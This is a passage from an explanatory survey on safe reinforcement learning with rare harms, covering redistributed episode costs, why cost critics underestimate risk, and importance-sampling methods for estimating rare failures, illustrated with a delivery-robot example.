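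Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spread the single cost over the whole episode before they train a critic. They first train a sequence model, a neural network that reads an episode step by step, to predict whether the episode will receive a cost of 1 or 0. If $\hat C_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, the new cost of that step is the change in the prediction:

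$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}$$

The prediction before the first step counts as zero. The cost at the last step $T$ also includes a correction, $C-\hat C_T$, where $C$ is the recorded cost of the episode. When the step costs are summed, each later prediction is added once and subtracted once, so only $C$ remains. The total for each episode is therefore right even if the model is poor. The same policies stay within a given cost limit as before, and the best of them is the same.

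Suppose that a perfect model predicts the probability of a fall at each step of a delivery robot's trip, and the trip ends in a fall. The prediction is 0.0001 at the depot, 0.001 on the wet patch and 0.02 after the loss of grip, and the recorded cost is 1. Redistribution assigns costs of 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.019 to those three steps and 0.98 to the final step. Even with a perfect model, 98 per cent of the cost stays on the final step, because a fall was still unlikely just before it happened. Redistribution moves much more of the cost when an early mistake makes the violation nearly certain, as when a car is already too close to brake in time. A model trained on only five falls in 50,000 trips might well predict zero throughout, and the correction would then put the whole cost back on the final step.

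The guarantee covers the undiscounted total cost of a whole episode, but not the cost that remains partway through. After the loss of grip, the probability of a fall is 0.02, and the perfect model has already assigned a cost of 0.02. The rest of the episode adds 0.98 if the robot falls and subtracts 0.02 if it recovers, which averages to zero. A critic that adds up future redistributed costs would therefore estimate a cost of zero at that point, despite the risk of a fall. A filter that uses these estimates to block actions above a threshold would have to add the cost already assigned. Gelo and colleagues use the redistributed costs as a penalty in training a policy, where the episode's total matters.

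They tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that must reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. For each task, they generated 5,000 episodes with policies that ignored safety. A script cut off each episode at its first violation, which in the driving task meant coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle. They trained policies on this fixed data with the same constrained learning algorithm and four versions of the cost: no cost, the original label on the last step, the output of a classifier trained to recognise dangerous steps, and the redistributed costs.

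Redistribution reduced violations roughly fivefold across the two tasks, with no statistically significant loss of reward. Maps of the driving critics' predictions suggest why. The critic trained on the original labels predicted almost no cost except at the point of violation, even when the car was already dangerously close to others, whereas with redistributed costs the prediction rose gradually as the car approached traffic. The method also kept its advantage when the data came from random driving, and was less sensitive than the alternatives to moving the stop labels by up to 15 steps or mislabeling a fifth of the episodes.

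These datasets contained frequent violations because the policies that generated them drove aggressively and ignored the danger zone. At the delivery robot's fall rate, 5,000 episodes would contain half a fall on average. The experiments therefore show that one label per episode can be enough when many episodes end badly, but not whether it is enough when only a few do. Gelo and colleagues add that the sequence model learns which steps tend to precede violations, whether or not those steps cause them. If the robot usually brakes as it starts to slide, the model may attribute part of the violation to braking.

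Two earlier methods also learn step-by-step costs from coarse labels, but they need new labels from an evaluator while the policy is training. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) uses an evaluator who only marks a stretch of behaviour as safe or unsafe. The agent is not given the costs or the limit. The model gives every step a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores to estimate the probability that the stretch so far is safe. Since no score can exceed 1, this probability cannot rise again after a bad step.

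Across 12 simulated control tasks, TraCeS kept the average cost below the hidden limit of 25 per episode. In most tasks it collected somewhat less reward than a standard algorithm that was given the costs and the limit. However, the scores gave little warning, because the inferred cost was usually highest in the five steps just after the true total passed the limit. This follows from the labels, which describe whether the behaviour so far has broken the limit. Gelo and colleagues instead train their model to predict how the episode will end.

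*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces RLSF, a method that assumes a known limit and learns which individual states are unsafe. An evaluator marks a segment of an episode as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. RLSF copies each segment's label to every state in it and trains a classifier on the result. Unsafe states always get the right label, while safe states get a mixture of right and wrong ones. The classifier counts a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. With enough data, this can only overestimate the cost, because the only mistakes are safe states counted as unsafe because they often occur near unsafe ones.

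To save labels, RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, it came within about 80 per cent of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true costs. When Low and Kumar compared RLSF with TraCeS on eight tasks, TraCeS used fewer labelled episodes in six, though RLSF had lower costs in several. But Chirra and colleagues had to label every state separately in the driving tasks and those with small obstacles. Contact with a small obstacle was too brief to locate from labels on longer segments, and the untrained driving policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been marked unsafe.

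The delivery robot has the opposite problem. With one label per trip, a wet patch appears in 5 unsafe trips and 4,995 safe ones, and a loss of grip appears in 5 unsafe trips and 245 safe ones. RLSF would classify both as safe and mark only the fall as unsafe. This would identify the violations correctly, but a critic would still have only five marked steps in 50,000 trips from which to learn what comes before a fall.

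## Why trained critics predict too little harm

So far, the errors in the delivery robot's estimates have mostly been noise, which averages out over many logs. Bias is error that remains after averaging, and trained cost critics are often biased toward zero. This bias has several causes, and the best understood is that agents use the critic's estimates to choose their actions.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

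Suppose the robot can react to a loss of grip in ten ways, each a different mix of braking and steering, and all ten have a true cost value of 0.02. The critic's estimate for each action is correct on average but contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A robot trying to avoid falls picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is almost certainly too low. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected lowest estimate is 0.02 − 0.0154, or about 0.005, a quarter of the true value.

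The general result takes two steps. The lowest estimate can never exceed the estimate for any particular action. Taking averages, the expected minimum can never exceed any action's true cost value, including the smallest one:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \hat Q_C(s,a)\Big]\;\le\;\min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

Here $\hat Q_C$ is the critic's estimate and $Q_C$ is the true cost value. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) described the opposite bias for rewards, where an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will overestimate its reward. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) apply the inequality to cost critics.

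All ten actions in the example are equally dangerous, so the harm comes from believing the estimate, not from which action is chosen. A filter with a limit of 0.01 should block all ten and stop the robot or call for help. But each action has a 16 per cent chance of an estimate below the limit, so at least one gets through 82 per cent of the time.

Rare harms make this worse because their estimates are noisier relative to the true value. If the log's 250 losses of grip were spread evenly over the ten reactions, each reaction would have 25 trials and, on average, half a fall. A table of frequencies would then contain at least one reaction with no recorded falls 99.99 per cent of the time, and the robot would choose such a reaction because its estimated risk would be zero.

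The bias also depends on how correlated the errors are. If all ten estimates were wrong by the same amount, picking the lowest would add no bias. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the bias halves and the expected minimum rises to about 0.012. A neural network probably makes similar errors for similar actions, so independent errors are close to the worst case.

Nor does the bias arise when a critic merely evaluates a fixed policy, because nothing then favours the low estimates. Under a Lagrangian penalty, training pushes the policy toward low estimated cost whenever the multiplier is above zero, which is mostly when the policy is near or over its limit. The policy shifts gradually instead of jumping to the lowest estimate, but a similar argument applies. Let $\pi$ be the policy after one small update that uses the true cost values, and $\hat\pi$ the policy after the same update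 with the critic's estimates. Averaged over states,

$$\hat Q_C(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\hat Q_C(\pi)\;\le\;Q_C(\pi)\;\le\;Q_C(\hat\pi)$$

The first inequality holds because the update to $\hat\pi$ lowers the estimated cost at least as much as the update to $\pi$ does. The last holds because the update to $\pi$ lowers the true cost at least as much as the update to $\hat\pi$ does. Gao and colleagues assume the middle one. If the noise has zero mean, its two sides are equal on average, because $\pi$ doesn't depend on the critic's errors. The estimated cost of the policy the agent follows is therefore too low.

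### How the error reaches earlier states

Temporal-difference learning passes this error back to earlier states. If the critic's estimate after a loss of grip is 0.005 instead of 0.02, it is 75 per cent too low, and the earlier targets are too low by the same proportion: 0.00025 instead of 0.001 at the wet patch, and 0.000025 instead of 0.0001 at the depot.

The error grows when the robot has further choices to make. Suppose it also has ten equally risky ways to cross the wet patch, and the noise in their estimates is again half the average estimate. The lowest estimate then averages about 0.00006, which is 94 per cent below the true value. Small biases can also build up over many steps. If every update lowers its target by $b$, the total bias $B$ settles where $B=b+\gamma B$, so $B=b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a bias of 0.0001 per step adds up to 0.01.

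An agent that mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one will try it, and the results can correct the underestimate. This works quickly when violations are common, but if the true risk is 0.02 per attempt, 36 per cent of agents that try the action 50 times will see no violation. Overestimates last longer because the agent avoids the action and collects no new data on it. Gao and colleagues note that this avoidance also makes overestimates spread less through the updates.

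### Comparing estimates with outcomes

Gao and colleagues tested whether the critic underestimates cost in two standard algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization and PID Lagrangian. At intervals during training, they compared the critic's estimates for various states with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly below those averages in several simulated environments. Wu and colleagues found severe underestimation in a third algorithm, SAC-Lag, which learns off-policy.

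This comparison is good evidence that underestimation occurs, but weaker evidence about why. Gao and colleagues point out in an appendix that a critic with random initial values probably starts below the true cost in dangerous regions. A critic still catching up from that low start would show the same gap as one with a minimisation bias.

The costs in these environments were also frequent. The simulated robots had to steer round hazards, stay inside a boundary or keep to a speed limit, and they were usually allowed 25 units of cost per episode. An average over 1,000 episodes is a good reference for costs like these. But the delivery robot would usually complete 1,000 trips without a fall, and a critic that predicted zero everywhere would then appear exactly right.

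### MICE

To counter the bias, Gao and colleagues add an artificial cost near places where something has already gone wrong. They call the method MICE, for Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation. Its memory holds the unsafe states that the policy from the previous round of training visited, compressed to a few numbers each. For every new state, the program finds the ten nearest states in the memory and calculates an intrinsic cost from their distances $\ell_i$:

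$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}}\,,\qquad \xi=0.001$$

A stored state identical to the new one contributes 1 to the sum, and one at a distance of 0.1 contributes 0.09. After rescaling, the program adds the intrinsic cost to the recorded cost in the critic's target, with a weight $\beta$:

$$c+\beta c^I+\gamma\,Q_C(s',a')$$

MICE raises the weight when the critic's last estimate was below the true cost value and lowers it when the estimate was above. This keeps the critic from permanently overestimating the cost. MICE also limits how far each update can move the policy, so the stored states remain relevant to what the agent does next.

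Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with ten million training steps and six random seeds for each. MICE had significantly fewer violations than the algorithms it extends and earned similar or better reward. In the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Two methods designed for zero violations did too, but they earned less reward. The gap between MICE's estimates and the averages over 1,000 episodes shrank toward zero.

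Replacing the intrinsic cost in MICE with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The benefit of MICE therefore depends on where it adds the cost.

The rule for $\beta$ needs the true cost value, which the critic is supposed to estimate. Gao and colleagues substitute the discounted cost along episodes sampled from the current policy, which works when most episodes contain some cost, but not when harm is rare. For the delivery robot, a sample of 1,000 trips would usually contain no harm, so the substitute would be zero. A critic that correctly estimated 0.0001 would then appear too high, and the rule would lower $\beta$ and remove the protection.

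The memory has the same problem because it holds only the previous round's violations. After a round without a fall, it would be empty and the intrinsic cost would be zero everywhere. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets when sampling unsafe states is impractical.

The added cost is also designed to fade. The rule multiplies the weight by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$th update, so for $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is about 0.00004 by the thousandth update. The proof that the critic converges to the true cost value relies on this fading and on every action being tried in every state infinitely often. If the first violation came late in training, the rule would add almost no cost for it.

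### Averaging with safe states

A network can also predict too little harm when nothing selects for low estimates. If it can't tell several states apart, it gives them all the same value, and the value that minimizes squared error is the average of their true values. Suppose the robot's sensors barely register a loss of grip, so the network treats all 5,000 crossings of a wet patch alike, whether or not the wheels slipped. If five of those crossings end in a fall, the network estimates the probability of a fall as 0.001 for every crossing. This is 20 times too low for the 250 crossings where the wheels slipped and too high for the other 4,750, which carry no risk.

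This kind of averaging moves predicted harm from the few dangerous states to the many safe ones but leaves the overall mean correct, so testing the average prediction would not reveal the error. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' observation that approximation error makes estimates slightly positive almost everywhere.

There is little direct evidence for smoothing in cost critics. Smoothing could explain why the driving critic that Gelo and colleagues trained on the original labels gave so little warning, but so could slow learning through long chains of updates, and their experiment was not designed to distinguish the two.

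### Harm that lies far ahead

Discounting lowers the cost value by definition, as in the example of the robot and the stairs 200 steps from the depot. It causes underestimation when the designer compares the discounted value with a limit meant for the undiscounted probability. Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.7 and blocked actions with an estimate above 0.1. A fall that is certain to happen seven steps later has a discounted value of $0.7^7$, or 0.08, so their filter would allow the action. Seven steps is a short time in their experiments, where one simulated robot walked in episodes of up to 500 steps.

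*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) also treats discounting as a $1-\gamma$ chance that the episode ends after each step. With a discount factor of 0.7, the episode lasts about three steps on average. A short horizon is enough if the agent can always avoid harm at the last moment. The safety proof by Srinivasan and colleagues assumes that every safe state offers a safe action, but a car that is already too close to brake in time has none.

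The obvious remedy is a discount factor closer to 1, but the factor can be set too high. *Recovery RL* (2020), a method that hands control to a separate recovery policy when the estimated risk is high, mapped its critic's predictions for several discount factors. Higher factors gave earlier warning near obstacles, but when the factor was too high, the predicted risk spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

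Another approach is to keep the discount and correct for it afterwards. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability that an agent will reach a goal safely. If success takes $T$ steps, discounting multiplies its contribution by $\gamma^T$. They train a second network to predict the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful episodes, then divide the discounted estimate by that average. In FrozenLake, a small grid game where the true probabilities were available for comparison, the correction brought the estimates substantially closer to them.

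The same arithmetic applies to harm, where an estimate that is too low is dangerous rather than cautious, as it would be for success. The correction would also have to learn $\gamma^T$ from episodes that ended in a violation. Five falls might be enough if they all happened about 200 steps from the depot, but they would be of little use if the distance varied widely.

### Taking the lower of two critics

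Some underestimation comes from methods that designers copied from reward learning. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced a popular method to stop agents from overestimating their reward, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) notes that taking the minimum makes overestimation less likely but underestimation more likely. Underestimating is cautious when the critic predicts reward, but a critic that underestimates cost predicts too little harm. At least one safety system, described in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), nevertheless uses the lower estimate from two cost critics to prevent overestimation.

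In the example with ten reactions, the expected lowest estimate from a single critic was about 0.005, against a true value of 0.02. If the robot uses the lower of two independent critics' estimates for each reaction and then picks the lowest result, the expected value falls to 0.0013. Using the higher of the two estimates raises it to about 0.013, which is still a third too low.

*Recovery RL* keeps the usual lower of two estimates for its task critic but takes the higher for its safety critic. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four, so that one low estimate cannot make an action look safe. Gao and colleagues tried taking the higher of two critics' estimates with PID Lagrangian on two navigation tasks, which reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remainder to correlation between the two networks,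 though in the robot example some bias would remain even without correlation. None of these papers measures how much harm results in practice from taking the lower of two cost estimates.

### Why a limit magnifies the error

An error of the same size usually does more damage in a cost critic than in a reward critic. Wu and colleagues explain that reward estimates can be far from the truth and still improve the policy, as long as they rank the actions correctly. A constrained algorithm also compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so a correct ranking is not enough. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same argument for policies trained on a fixed dataset.

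Suppose the cost limit is 25, the policy's true cost is 26 and the critic's estimate is 24. The error is only about 8 per cent, but it makes the Lagrange multiplier fall when it should rise. The penalty weakens, and the policy takes more risks until its estimated cost reaches 25. As long as the estimate stays 2 units too low, training will hold the true cost at 27, above the limit.

For rare harms, the critic's relative error determines how far the true rate can exceed the limit. If the delivery robot's limit is 1 fall in 10,000 trips and its critic predicts a quarter of the true risk, training can settle at 4 falls in 10,000 trips while the critic's estimate equals the limit. If the critic overestimates the risk, the robot gives up some speed for more safety than the operator asked for.

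### When critics predict too much harm

Critics sometimes predict too much harm. Srinivasan and colleagues found that early in training their critic predicted failure after most actions and wrongly rejected many safe ones. They had to calculate its targets with actions from the unfiltered policy, because the filter would have ruled out too many actions. They also trained it on a small store of recent episodes, which gave better estimates of the failure probability in practice. Even so, when a robotic hand had to turn a cube, the filtered policy dropped the cube less often than an unfiltered one but performed worse overall. Failures were common at the start of these experiments, so the critic had many to learn from.

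Violations can also continue when the critic gives adequate warning. In most of the tasks in *Recovery RL*, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to escape it. That critic was unusually well prepared, because the designers had deliberately collected examples of violations before training began.

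Zhang and Guo guard against overestimation in two ways. They cap the critic's forecast at the cost limit before using it to weight the reward. The cap can shrink a penalty, but it is fairly harmless because a forecast at the cap already brings the total to the limit, so an excessive total cannot look acceptable. They also add $\lambda$ times the squared estimate to the training error, where $\lambda$ is now a fixed setting, and this pulls every estimate toward zero. In a table with one entry per state, the best estimate becomes the target divided by $1+\lambda$. Because each estimate is used to compute the one for the step before it, the reduction repeats at every step. With $\lambda=0.01$, a harm 100 steps away would lose 63 per cent of its estimated cost, on top of any discounting.

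## Drawing rare events more often: importance sampling

Much of a critic's bias toward zero starts as noise from having few falls to learn from. An operator with an adjustable simulator can make falls more common in simulation and then correct the estimates for the change. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Unlike the staged trials described earlier, which started partway through a trip, importance sampling runs whole trips with altered odds.

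### Reweighting the samples

Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of an episode $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulator. The altered distribution $q$ is the proposal distribution. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the episode ends in a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Each episode gets an importance weight $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$, and the estimate is the average of $w(x)f(x)$. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[wf]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\sum_x p(x)f(x)=\mathbb{E}_p[f]$$

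The proposal cancels out, so the estimate is correct on average whichever proposal the operator chooses, as long as every violation that can happen in reality can also happen in the simulator.

Suppose the delivery robot's simulator raises the chance of a wet patch from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of then losing grip from 0.05 to 0.5, and the chance of then falling from 0.02 to 0.4. One trip in ten now ends in a fall, and every fall has the same weight, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001. In 50,000 trips the operator sees about 5,000 falls instead of 5. Multiplying the frequency of falls by the weight gives 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, the true rate. The relative error drops from 45 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Reaching that error with a plain frequency would take about 56 million trips.

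An operator who knew those three probabilities could multiply them instead of sampling, so the example only shows the arithmetic. Importance sampling is useful when the operator knows how often inputs occur, such as a given amount of water on the floor or noise in a wheel sensor, but has to run the simulator to find out which of them make the robot fall.

### The best proposal contains the answer

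If $\mu$ is the true probability of a violation, the best possible proposal is

$$q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)f(x)}{\mu}$$

Under this proposal every episode ends in a violation and has a weight of exactly $\mu$, so a single episode would give the right answer with zero variance. But calculating the weight requires knowing $\mu$, which is what the operator wants to estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) therefore approaches the ideal proposal for language models in rounds, using the failures from each round to shape the next proposal.

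For a process with many steps, the ideal proposal requires even more knowledge. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, use a rule for choosing each random disturbance $u$, such as a push or a gust of wind:

$$q^*(u\mid s)=p(u\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,u)}{V(s)}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability of failure from state $s$, and $Q(s,u)$ is that probability after disturbance $u$. The rule assumes that the disturbance determines the next state. A disturbance that doubles the risk should occur twice as often as it naturally does. On the wet patch, losing grip raises the robot's risk twentyfold, from 0.001 to 0.02, so the ideal simulator would raise the probability of losing grip from 0.05 to 1. Finding this proposal for every state would require a perfect cost critic.

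Even an imperfect proposal can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. According to *Safe Start*, the number grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$ for good methods in well-understood problems, whereas a plain frequency estimate needs a number proportional to $1/p$. But *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) warns that importance sampling sometimes fails completely, and quotes the statistician Art Owen, who called it "the hardest variance reduction method to use well". If the first round contains no violations, there is almost no information for improving the proposal, which is known as the cold start problem. A badly matched proposal can also give the estimate infinite variance.

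### Weights over long episodes

The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose each step includes a fair coin flip, which the simulator biases to about 65 per cent heads. The weight of one flip averages 1, and its square averages about 1.1. For independent steps these averages multiply, so after 100 steps the average squared weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. A typical episode has a weight of about 0.01, but a few have weights so large that the average is still 1.

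A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of episodes by the average squared weight. By this rule, 50,000 such episodes are equivalent to fewer than four equally weighted ones. The loss can be substantial in short tests too. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 50 weighted trials of a robot arm picking up a banana, with an effective sample size of about 12.

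A weight that is a long product causes trouble only if it varies substantially among episodes that end in the same harm. It was nearly the same for all of the robot's falls. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) studies a harm where the weights can vary, an overflow in a line of two queues. Many sequences of arrivals and departures can lead to an overflow, and a change to the sampling probabilities that suits one sequence can give another an enormous weight.

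Zhao and Chen avoid the product by learning how much more often the original system visits each state than the altered one does, and weighting each visit by that ratio. With 100,000 simulated steps, as the probability fell from about 5 in 10 billion to 1.5 in a trillion, the relative error rose from 57 to 324 per cent for the standard method and from 19 to 45 per cent for their best version. They chose queue settings for which the standard method was already known to be inefficient. Their network also failed to learn the ratio without one particular component in its training objective.

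### Frank, Mannor and Precup: events with a known rate

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, combined importance sampling with temporal-difference learning. They consider events that the agent does not cause, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. In state $s$, such an event happens with a small known probability $\varepsilon$. A distribution $g$, which doesn't depend on the agent's action, then determines the next state. Otherwise the next state comes from the normal distribution $f$:

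$$p(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,f(s'\mid s,a)+\varepsilon\,g(s'\mid s)$$

The simulator leaves $f$ and $g$ unchanged and replaces $\varepsilon$ with a larger rate $\hat\varepsilon$. Normal operation never leads to the states that follow a rare event, so the program can identify which distribution produced each step. The weight is $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ after a rare event and $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$ after a normal step. The operator doesn't need to know $f$ or $g$ because they cancel in the weight.

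The program multiplies the temporal-difference target by the weight:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta\,\big[w\,(r+\gamma V(s'))-V(s)\big]$$

In the simplest version with a table of values, each update needs only the weight of the latest step, which avoids the long product.

The program also chooses $\hat\varepsilon$ as it learns. For each state, it keeps a running average $T$ of the part of the state's value that comes through rare events, and another, $U$, of the part that comes through normal steps. It starts with $\hat\varepsilon=1/2$, then sets it to $T/(T+U)$ after every step, within limits that keep both kinds of step possible. Rare events therefore occur in the simulator in proportion to how much they contribute to the value, however rare they are in reality.

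The first test used randomly generated processes with ten normal states and one rare-event state. The event had a probability of 0.001 per step and a reward of around 10,000, compared with about 1 for a normal step. With the test's discount factor of 0.7, the formula gives a best simulated rate of roughly 0.27. Over 70 runs, Frank and colleagues' method was more accurate than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though they gave the ordinary method 2,300 steps for each step of their own. Their method did almost as well as an older algorithm that can be used only when every transition probability is known and can be controlled.

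The second test was a telecommunications network that linked ten cities with nine cables. Each cable failed about once in 1,460 days, and any failure cut the network in two and led to large penalties. The policy added capacity to busy cables but built no spare routes. The program settled on a simulated failure rate of 0.155 per day across the network, or about one failure every 54 days for each cable. Frank and colleagues give the true daily rate as about 0.009, though nine cables at the stated rate would give about 0.006.

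The new method's estimate of the policy's value settled quickly. The ordinary method's estimate fluctuated widely but reached the same value in longer runs. Each simulated episode lasted ten years and, at the natural failure rate, would include about 22 days with a failure, so the ordinary method had plenty of failures to learn from. The test shows that importance sampling can speed up learning, but it did not try the method on an event that is usually missing from the data.

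The method needs a simulator with an adjustable event rate, and the operator must know the true rate. If the true rate is twice the assumed one, the estimated harm from the event will be about half what it should be. The events must also be independent of the agent's actions. A child running into the corridor could meet this condition, but the delivery robot's loss of grip does not, because it depends on how fast the robot drives.

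Ciosek and Whiteson's *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events* introduces OFFER, a method that removes the need to name the rare event in advance. While training the policy, OFFER adjusts variables in the simulator such as wind speed or friction. It chooses their distribution to reduce the noise in the policy's updates, which leads it to the rare conditions that matter. On three versions of a task where a car must climb a hill, and on a simulated robot arm, OFFER had lower penalties than the same training without altered conditions. Its weights are again products over whole episodes, and it still needs the true distribution of the variables.

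### Uesato and colleagues: learning from weaker agents

When nobody knows the dangerous conditions in advance, a program has to learn them from failures, but a well-trained agent rarely fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, therefore used failures from earlier in the agent's training.

Their tester controls only the starting conditions. In a driving simulator this was the shape of the track, and for a simulated humanoid it was the starting pose. Everything that happens afterwards is left to chance. A neural network, the failure predictor, estimates the probability $f(x)$ that an episode starting from $x$ will fail. The best proposal is then

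$$q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

The square root appears because the outcome is still random once the start is fixed. The average squared value of a weighted sample is the sum of $p(x)^2f(x)/q(x)$ over all starts, and this choice of $q$ minimizes it. If one start is four times as dangerous as another, its ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ should be only twice as large. If the start fully determined the outcome, $f$ would be either 0 or 1, and the formula would give the zero-variance proposal.

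Importance sampling reduces the error less when only the starting conditions can be controlled. If the delivery robot's operator could choose trips with a wet patch but not control what happened next, 50,000 trips would give a relative error of 14 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent from altering all three steps.

To sample from the proposal, the program draws a start from the normal distribution and accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. It runs the agent only from accepted starts and counts each failure as $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. It then averages over these runs and multiplies the result by the mean of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over many starts from the normal distribution. Checking these starts takes little computation because the predictor is much faster than the simulator.

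After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, the final humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. Running it for another 300,000 episodes would produce about three falls, too few to train a predictor. The training records contained many more failures by earlier versions of the agent, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on the last 200,000 training episodes. They gave it the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

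The predictor can be useful even if it is wrong about how often the final agent fails, as long as it gets the relative danger of different starts right. If it overestimates the risk by the same factor for every start, that factor cancels when the program calculates the estimate.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
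| Median speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the risk, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the risk, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The program drew 1,000 starts for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid, ran the agent from the start with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. For the humanoid, this cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including training the predictor. The figures for estimating the risk are the numbers of episodes needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time. The saving is much smaller for estimating the risk because an estimate must account for every way of failing, while a search can stop at the first failure.

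Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 test episodes, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Later versions were not always safer, so taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

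### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

Uesato and colleagues say the method would not suffice if the final agent's failures had nothing in common with those of its earlier versions. Their results suggest that the failures were similar enough in these two tasks. The guided estimates reliably came close to the true rates, which they had measured separately with 5 million episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. An estimate within a factor of three of the true rate could still miss half of the failures, but the method also had an advantage with stricter margins.

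A simpler search in the same paper shows how the assumption can fail. It reran the final agent from every start that had caused a failure in training. This usually found failures faster than random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found none, even though the agent could still fail from other starts. The agent had apparently learned to handle those poses without losing the underlying weakness. A predictor has a better chance of finding such failures because it can generalise to similar poses, but it cannot learn about a type of failure that appears only in the final agent.

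### When the proposal misses a type of failure

Suppose only half of the delivery robot's falls happen on wet patches and the other half on polished floors, each type at a true rate of 0.00005 per trip. The operator knows about the wet patches and makes those falls happen on one simulated trip in ten, so each has a weight of 0.0005. The altered simulator makes falls on polished floors rarer than in reality, at one in a million trips, so each has a weight of 50.

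The estimate is still correct on average, but 95 per cent of samples of 50,000 trips contain no fall on a polished floor and give an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true rate. In nearly all the others, a single such fall raises the estimate to about 0.00105, ten times the true rate. The operator usually sees a low estimate based on about 5,000 falls, with a calculated error of only 1.3 per cent. Nothing in the sample shows that half the danger is missing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

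A common safeguard, called a defensive mixture, is to draw some episodes from the normal distribution. If a tenth of the trips are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this limit to prove guarantees for a finite number of samples. In the robot example, a fall on a polished floor would now raise the estimate to only a little over twice the true rate. But about three-quarters of samples would still contain no such fall, because normal trips rarely end in one.

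Several proposals can work better than one if each specialises in a different type of failure. Corso and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep upright against random pushes. The pendulum could fall to the left or to the right, with a total failure rate of about 2 in 100,000. With a single learned proposal and pushes of any size, their more accurate algorithm usually found failures on only one side, and its estimate was about half the true rate. With two proposals, the average bias was −4 per cent. Defensive mixing did not improve the results, probably because the normal trips never produced a failure.

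The number of failure types is usually unknown, unlike in the pendulum example, where the designer knew there were two sides to fall on. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a two-dimensional test problem with three separate failure regions, one of which adaptive methods easily miss. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains several flexible proposal distributions to repel one another so that they spread over different regions. This method gave accurate, stable estimates on a range of engineering problems without needing the number of failure types in advance. It still cannot guarantee that a search with a limited number of samples will find every type.

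### Proposals that act at every step

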